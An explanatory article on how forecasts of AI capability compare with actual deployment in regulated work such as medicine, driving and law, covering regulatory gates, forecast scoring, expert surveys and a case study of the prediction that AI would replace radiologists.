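# How AI Capability Forecasts Compare with Actual Deployment in Regulated Work

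## What would count as an AI forecast coming true in regulated work?

Regulated work, such as medicine, law and driving for hire, legally requires a licence, a product approval or an operating permit. For about a decade, prominent people have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would soon do the work of radiologists, drivers and lawyers, often in a single sentence such as "AI will do this job within five years". Such a forecast can be right about what AI is able to do but wrong about how widely it is used, because by the fifth year a system may match specialists in a trial while hardly anyone in the occupation works with it.

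The sentence combines two predictions. A capability forecast is a prediction that an AI system will be able to perform a task at a stated level by a stated date. A deployment forecast is a prediction that AI will be in use for a task, at a stated scale, by a stated date. Careful surveys try to ask about one at a time. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They told those forecasting when machines would outperform human workers at every task to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For 39 narrower tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to, so these forecasts could come true even if nobody used the system.

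Even with that instruction, the wording changed the answers considerably. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. The two questions are nearly identical, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One possibility they raise is that some respondents thought the occupations question was about adoption, despite the instruction.

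Adoption also may not keep pace with AI's capabilities. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) presents an economic model in which providers earn income from human reviews that AI displaces. Past a certain level of capability, and under certain conditions, each improvement costs providers more in lost review income than it saves them, and adoption falls further short of what would be best for patients. The paper derives this result from assumptions, not hospital measurements, but it shows that a correct forecast of capability does not guarantee a correct forecast of deployment.

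### Four kinds of gate

Legal requirements explain part of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. The law sets four kinds of preconditions for regulated work, and one task may have to meet several of them.

A personal licence gives a named person the legal authority to work in an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 21.6% of employed Americans held one in 2025, compared with 59.8% in legal occupations and 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technical staff. *Regulated professions*, part of the EU's ESCO classification of occupations, uses a wider definition that covers any profession whose access, scope of practice or title the law regulates.

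Product approval applies to the tool. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including AI software, before they go on sale. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* lists three routes: clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market; De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, the most demanding.

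An operating permit covers an activity in a particular place. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

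Liability for harm works differently, because no official grants permission in advance. Makers, insurers and professionals hold back or insist on checks because they may have to pay for damage. The EU's new rules on defective products apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that the rules expose software developers and providers of AI systems to strict liability, meaning that an injured person need not prove fault. The directive's scope is still unsettled. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* describes the difficulty of separating software supplied as a service, which the directive covers, from a genuine service, which it does not.

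### From demonstration to substitution

A system that ends up doing regulated work in place of people will usually have gone through seven stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A test or trial has given the first credible showing that a system can do the task |
| Validation on new data | The system has held up on cases, sites or populations that played no part in building it |
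| Authorisation | A public body has given legal permission to sell or operate the system for a stated use |
| First paid use | Someone pays for the system in ordinary work, outside a trial |
| Routine use | A substantial share of those who could use the system do so regularly |
| Unsupervised use | The system's outputs take effect without a human checking each one |
| Substitution | AI does work in place of people, as opposed to helping them do it |

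Validation has its own row because a system that tests well in one setting may perform worse in another. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, gathered 28 deployment cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems scored well on standard tests but did not deliver comparable value in use. They chose the cases to support an argument, so the collection shows that this happens in several fields but not how often.

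Vague wording causes the most trouble when a forecast doesn't distinguish first paid use from routine use. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates adoption, a decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider social process through which the level of adoption rises. It cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it infrequently, that came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. A forecast of "widespread use" by that month could be called correct based on the share of adults, but would be hard to defend based on the share of work hours.

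The rows follow the usual order, but a system can skip steps or take them in a different order. A tool that needs no product approval can go straight from demonstration to paying customers, and a regulator may authorise a system before anyone has tried it on data from a different hospital. Substitution can also happen without unsupervised use. If one professional uses an AI system and checks the output that three professionals used to produce, two jobs have gone even though a human still reviews everything.

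### What a forecast has to name

A forecast must specify a stage, date, place and scale before anyone can score it. Place matters because legal permission covers a limited territory, whose size varies widely. California's permits for driverless vehicles cover only California's roads, while EU law provides for automatic recognition of qualifications across Europe for some professions, according to ESCO. Scale matters most for routine use and substitution, because "some" and "most" would be very different outcomes.

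Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, state the date explicitly, name an authoritative source for the outcome and provide for the case where that source stops publishing. It also recommends a test that it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which is to ask whether a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively whether the event, as worded, had happened. "AI will do the job of a pharmacist" fails this test because a clairvoyant who could see every pharmacy would still have to ask what "do the job" means.

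Wording that looks precise can also be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made from a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the bet didn't define "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle it. Deployment forecasts also rely on words like "regularly".

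The Forecasting Research Institute offers a better model. It runs a monthly panel of AI experts, economists, policy specialists and others, and it asks them, for example, what share of all US rideshare trips autonomous vehicles will provide by the end of 2030. That question specifies the measure, country, date and scale. A forecast also needs to name its data source, because estimates can differ. The panel's baseline for the share of US work hours that generative AI assisted in November 2024 is about 4.1%, while the essay on normal technology gives a range of 0.5% to 3.5% for August 2024. Use may have grown that quickly, or the two estimates may count differently. Whether a forecast of "4% of work hours by the end of 2024" came true could depend on which estimate the judge used.

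### Ways of scoring

The simplest way to score a forecast is as a hit or a miss. It is a hit if the predicted stage arrived by the predicted date, in the predicted place and at the predicted scale. This method is easy to apply, but it discards a lot of information. For example, a forecast that came true a month late counts the same as one that was wrong by twenty years.

A forecaster's error is the time between the date in the forecast and the date when the predicted stage arrived. Deployment lag is the time from demonstration to a named later stage, such as authorisation or routine use, and it can be measured whether or not anyone made a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives rough figures. Healthcare systems that reach human-level diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years before widespread deployment, while coding assistants spread widely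 among software developers within one to four years of release. The first figure is counted from research performance and the second from release, so it would be a mistake to subtract one from the other. If a system has not yet reached a stage, its lag can only be given as a minimum, such as "at least eight years". Leaving such systems out of an average makes deployment look faster than it is.

A third method, the Brier score, can be used if the forecaster gave a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and a 30% forecast scores 0.09. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.49. The score for a set of forecasts is the mean of these squared differences (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier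 Scores*).

The method comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and states f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when f equals p, so stating p gives the best (lowest) expected score. Someone who believes 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.40 by saying 100%.

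A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example, a forecaster gave the chance of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three. The forecaster scored 0.19, about 55% less error than the 0.42 from stating 30% every time. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice what the modern form gives.) Some sets of events are also harder to forecast than others. In the modern form, always saying 5% for something that happens 5% of the time scores 0.0475, while always saying 50% for something that happens half the time scores 0.25, even though both forecasts use only how often the event happens. For this reason, training material from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, advises against comparing Brier scores across different samples.

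Most famous predictions about AI and jobs don't include a probability. Reading "will" as 100% would give every miss the worst possible score of 1, though the speaker may have meant something nearer 70%. The only fair measures of these predictions are whether they came true and how many years off they were. Even when a forecaster gives a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of their skill, because one in ten of a good forecaster's 90% predictions should fail.

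### Forecasts whose dates have not passed

A forecast has failed only if its date has passed and the stage it predicted has not been reached. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 8%. Slow growth before 2030 ends might make one forecast look better than the other, but it would not make either wrong.

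Counting open forecasts as failures inflates the number of failures. Less obviously, leaving them out inflates the success rate, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2026 but cannot fail before 2030. The forecasts settled so far therefore include the early successes but none of the later failures. Grouping forecasts by due date and scoring each group only after that date has passed avoids this problem.

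Some predictions come as a series, and each one is scored separately. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If this hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the first prediction scores 0.01 and the second stays open for another twenty years. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts something by 2025 and moves the date to 2030 when it doesn't happen has made two forecasts, one failed and one open. A prediction with no date can never fail, so it earns no credit either. Metaculus likewise gives no score to questions it closes as ambiguous.

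### An invented example

In this invented example, a forecaster says on 1 January 2016 that there is an 80% chance AI will check hospital prescriptions within five years (by 31 December 2020). In June 2018, a trial shows that a system catches dosing errors as reliably as hospital pharmacists do. The regulator authorises the system in June 2022. By June 2026, one in five hospitals uses it daily, with a pharmacist confirming each result. A judge who takes "routine use" to mean use in half of all hospitals could read the forecast in three ways.

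| Stage | When it arrived | Verdict at the end of 2020 | Brier score for 80% | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | June 2018 | Hit | 0.04 | Not applicable |
| Authorisation | June 2022 | Miss, by about 18 months | 0.64 | 4 years |
| Routine use | Not by June 2026 | Miss, by more than 5 years | 0.64 | At least 8 years |

The forecaster can point to 2018 and a critic to 2026 because they agree on the facts but disagree about what the forecaster predicted. Giving a separate probability for each stage would have prevented the dispute. Each stage depends on the one before it, so the probabilities can only fall or stay level from one stage to the next. A forecaster who had said 80% for demonstration, 50% for authorisation and 15% for routine use would have had an average Brier score of about 0.10, where lower is better, compared with 0.44 for saying 80% for all three. If the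 same person had also predicted in 2016 that half of all hospitals would be using the system by the end of 2030, that forecast would still be open.

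## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability itself been?

Since 2022, careful forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests with measurable results. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included superforecasters and subject specialists, and that they had an incentive to be accurate. Of the 172 questions, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

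### The 2022 tournament

Three of the settled questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. A fourth question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

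| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and one of 8.6% gets 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The four failures are not independent, though. The same few families of language models produced rapid gains in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so anyone who underrated those models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four.

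Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on the AI questions, but not overall. Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, but it showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

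The simple rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success doesn't show that extrapolating the trend would have predicted the AI results, and the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The comparison does support starting from the trend and departing from it only for a good reason.

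### What AI researchers expect

The forecasts in surveys of AI researchers extend much further into the future. Grace and her co-workers have run three of these surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered, 21% of those invited. The third had 2,778 respondents.

In each survey, some respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a similar question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines "could be built" to do every occupation to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. In the 2023 survey, both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

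Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50% probability.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

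Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that brought ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Nobody can yet score the two long-range forecasts, but such large revisions in one year suggest that respondents did not hold their answers firmly. Respondents also disagreed widely. In 2016, those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

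One of the two main readings of the gap between the questions is that researchers expect a deployment lag of about 70 years, with machines able to do everything long before they hold every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, interprets the later date this way, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question's wording does not support this interpretation, since it is about machines that "could be built", although some respondents may have misread it.

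The other reading is that the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The word "occupations" may also have brought to mind more physical work than "tasks" did. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

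Framing strongly affected these answers in the 2023 survey. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of outperforming people at every task. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. The first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, although the definition was the same. This 17-year difference is large but still much smaller than the 69-year gap, and the survey can't show how much of the rest comes from respondents thinking about adoption. Asking one random group about feasibility and another explicitly about use would help to separate the explanations. Until someone does that, the gap is a poor estimate of deployment lag.

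The first survey also covered two kinds of regulated work. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at truck driving by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. These are forecasts of capability, so the one about trucks could come true even if no regulator allowed driverless trucks on public roads.

### A panel that forecasts use as well

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its monthly panel, which supplied the rideshare forecasts discussed earlier, separate questions about AI capability and use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many questions, participants give low, middle and high forecasts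 and write out their reasons.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts also thought there was a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The institute told participants that the current share was about 2%, which may have affected their answers. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised it to a midpoint of 4.1%, so the experts' forecast implies a little more than a fourfold rise rather than the ninefold rise they thought they were predicting. The measure also counts any hour in which AI helped, in any occupation, such as when a lawyer drafts a letter with a chatbot. It doesn't track job losses or regulatory approval.

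The experts were more cautious than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" 2030 scenario, which comes closest to those predictions, and a 28% chance to the "slow" one, in which AI stays near its 2025 abilities.

In April and May 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, and their ratings were somewhat higher than in the first survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On the rating scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

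The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date, assuming that happened, was 2050. Without that assumption, the date is later. For someone who held all the median views, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which would be somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The definition covers ability, price and availability but not use, so such a system could exist without hospitals and law firms using it.

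A few of the panel's capability forecasts already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest. The panel's forecast for time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, was also close to coming true by May 2026, more than seven months before the forecast date.

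### Forecasts scored on a fixed date

These early results are skewed because the forecasts are still open. A survey whose forecasts all resolve on the same date avoids this problem.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on how AI would progress in 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, respondents expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model scored 81%. Revenue was about double what they expected.

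The respondents differed from the tournament's participants. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as fairly junior and inclined to expect advanced AI soon. They also forecast only one year ahead. Either difference could explain why they didn't make the large underestimates seen in the tournament.

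Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within three years. The group later estimated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In recent years, though, forecasters have more often expected too little progress, and that error was smallest among people who followed AI closely and forecast only a year ahead.

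### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Before co-writing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known successful forecast in the field, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). *What 2026 looks like* describes each year from 2022 to 2026, building each on the one before. Kokotajlo meant it as one plausible path and expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

Both critics and admirers of Kokotajlo's scenario credit its technical predictions. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls them "eerily accurate" but judges that the predictions about social effects did not even point in the right direction overall, a criticism Kokotajlo has conceded. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) marks seven of nine predictions for 2022 as fully correct, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The technical predictions generally did better than the social ones, and the predictions tended to be too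 cautious about capability. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on one person's intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much.

The praise is largely deserved. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo expected large companies to turn their language models into chatbots by 2022, and intense hype to follow in 2023. Kokotajlo also expected developers in 2025 to lose interest in ever-larger models and instead let models run longer before answering. This is roughly what happened with the "reasoning" models that companies began to release in late 2024. The clearest technical miss was too cautious a forecast for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. AI was expected to match human experts in 2025 but did so in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes.

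Most of the failed social predictions were about politics and persuasion. By 2026, AI-driven propaganda and censorship were supposed to have divided the internet into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. American Christians were supposed to have their own email, social network and payment system. None of this happened in anything like that form.

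Kokotajlo did not assume that capable AI would quickly take over people's work. In the entry for 2023, he wrote that self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". In the entry for 2026, AI assistants do valuable work and some people lose their jobs, but world economic growth has not sped up. Apart from cars and drones, the scenario has almost nothing on regulated work. It is good evidence that technical progress is easier to foresee than its effects on society, but it is not an example of overestimated deployment.

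### Too low on capability, too high on deployment

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's test performance on all four measures, but they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants were therefore not simply pessimistic about technology. Carbon capture has different obstacles from AI, though, so this doesn't show that AI forecasts will fail in the same way.

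Forecasters sometimes underestimate deployment too. AI companies' 2025 revenue, which came from customers paying to use their products, grew faster than the survey's respondents expected. But most of those customers didn't need a regulator's permission, and a company can sell many subscriptions without any of them replacing a licensed professional.

In regulated work, the date of routine use is the date AI demonstrates a capability plus the deployment lag, and a forecaster can misjudge the two parts in opposite directions. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expected AI to match specialists at a task in 2030 and to be in routine use in 2032, but AI actually matches them in 2026 and enters routine use in 2036. The forecast was four years too late on capability and four years too early on deployment. Correcting only the capability date would have made the deployment forecast worse, because adding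 the same two-year lag to 2026 gives 2028, which is eight years too early.

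## What became of the forecast that AI would replace radiologists?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" before five years were out, reasoning that a deep learning system, which learns from large numbers of examples, would gain far more experience than any doctor. Many retellings leave out a longer timeline that Hinton allowed for, quoted in The New Republic (2024): "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

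The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk and found it compelling at the time, separates the prediction about ability from the advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients would need. It implied a deployment forecast as well. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a student who took the advice in 2016 would have given up a career that began in about 2022 and lasted for decades. Giving that up made sense only if AI would take over most of the work by 2022 or soon afterwards.

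The five-year date passed in 2021 and the ten-year date fell in 2026. The verdict depends on what the forecast meant.

| Possible meaning | When it came true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at finding some single conditions in tests | 2017 | Hit within five years |
| AI reads the full range of scans better than radiologists | Not yet shown | Miss |
| AI may legally report some scans with no radiologist | 2022, in the EU | Hit within ten years |
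| A substantial share of radiologists use AI | By 2024, about half in the US | Arguably a hit within ten years |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | Not yet | Miss |

### Tests and trials

CheXNet, a model released in 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Deena Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and could classify a new scan in under a second on a single consumer graphics card. Several companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests, and together these models cover hundreds of diseases.

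However, pneumonia on a chest X-ray is a small part of what radiologists look for. Most models still perform one task on one type of image, so a radiologist who wanted AI help with a normal day's work would have to switch between dozens of them. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total, but those conditions account for a minority of American imaging. Models are also often less accurate when used at a new hospital.

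Breast screening provides the best recent evidence because researchers have tested AI there on large numbers of women during ordinary care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot suspicious areas. About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, and total reading work fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

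MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the whole interval falls below that limit. Because the interval also includes 1, the trial can't show that AI reduces interval cancers. AI-supported screening did detect a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, with no more false alarms.

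*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger German study of about 460,000 women at 12 sites. For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6%. These rates are statistically adjusted because the radiologists used the software more often on mammograms that it rated as normal. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The researchers tested their method on a sham intervention and found almost no effect, which is reassuring, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

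The combination worked in PRAIM because the software and the radiologists each caught cancers that the other missed. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists in the same group also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

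A smaller British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gain when AI ran alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that the two readers had cleared. Doctors reviewed these, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. The researchers estimate from a simulation that AI could also cut reading work by up to 31%. The software could not assess about a tenth of the mammograms because they fell outside its permitted uses.

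These studies compared radiologists with and without AI, so they did not directly test Hinton's prediction that AI would do better than radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, also covers AI reading mammograms alone. The AI did well on average, with an AUC of 0.89 (the chance that it rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one). But the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96, and the review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader, not as a replacement.

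### Permission and everyday use

By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Many of the radiology devices address the same few conditions, so their number is a poor measure of how much of radiologists' work they cover. Nearly all of them assist a doctor. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone, including proof that it will reject images it cannot read reliably.

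Radiologists use AI less than one would expect from the number of products. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* puts the current US figure at roughly half. These figures may count someone who uses one tool once a week the same as someone who uses ten all day. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Many detection tools have failed in practice because they raise so many alerts that radiologists lose time checking them.

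The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, according to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025). Some sharpen images or speed up scanning. Others look for blood clots on scans ordered for other reasons, or move the most worrying images to the front of the queue. One measures the volume of a kidney, which saves 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Radiologist Theodora Potretzke used to take this measurement largely by hand and is happy to let the model do it, but she does not want it to draw the conclusions.

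Some breast screening programmes use AI more than most hospitals do. After one Danish region began using it routinely, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and reading work fell by a third. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. Vara says that more than 60% of Germany's screening programme runs on its platform, but radiologists can read mammograms there without the AI features. At the sites in the PRAIM study, at least one reader used those features for 56% of the women.

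### Jobs, pay and training

The prediction about jobs failed most clearly. In 2025 American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates for qualified radiologists were the highest ever. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 open job advertisements had been up for more than 60 days, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

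Radiologists' pay also rose. Mousa reports an average income of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. The two figures probably describe consecutive years, because a 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before, which is close to Mousa's figure.

The most quoted employment figure comes from Mayo, where the radiology staff grew by 55% after Hinton's 2016 forecast, to more than 400. Across the United States, the number of active radiologists grew by only about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Mayo shows that a hospital can use AI heavily and still hire radiologists, but its growth is a poor measure of the profession's, because a famous hospital can attract patients and staff from elsewhere. The American College of Radiology expects 26% more radiologists in 30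 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

Hinton's advice may have worsened the shortage of radiologists and contributed to today's vacancies and high pay. In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter links the advice to a loss of interest among American medical students. Radiology had always been very competitive, but in 2020 graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of the training places, though graduates of foreign schools could fill the rest. A radiology trainee writing in The New Republic knew a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Nobody has measured how many radiologists the profession lost this way.

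### Why employment rose

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking that colleagues had ordered the right examination.

If reading takes 36% of the time each case requires and AI halves the reading time, each case takes 82% as long as before, so the same staff can handle 22% more cases (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22). Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up the entire saving. Even if AI did all the reading, a department with a constant caseload would still need 64% of its radiologists. The 36% figure is old, though, and comes only from hospitals. Radiologists who work from home and read scans all day are probably at greater risk of being replaced by AI.

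The other main explanation is that faster reading shortens waiting times, which leads doctors to order more scans. Mousa's example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the switch, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Meanwhile, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008.

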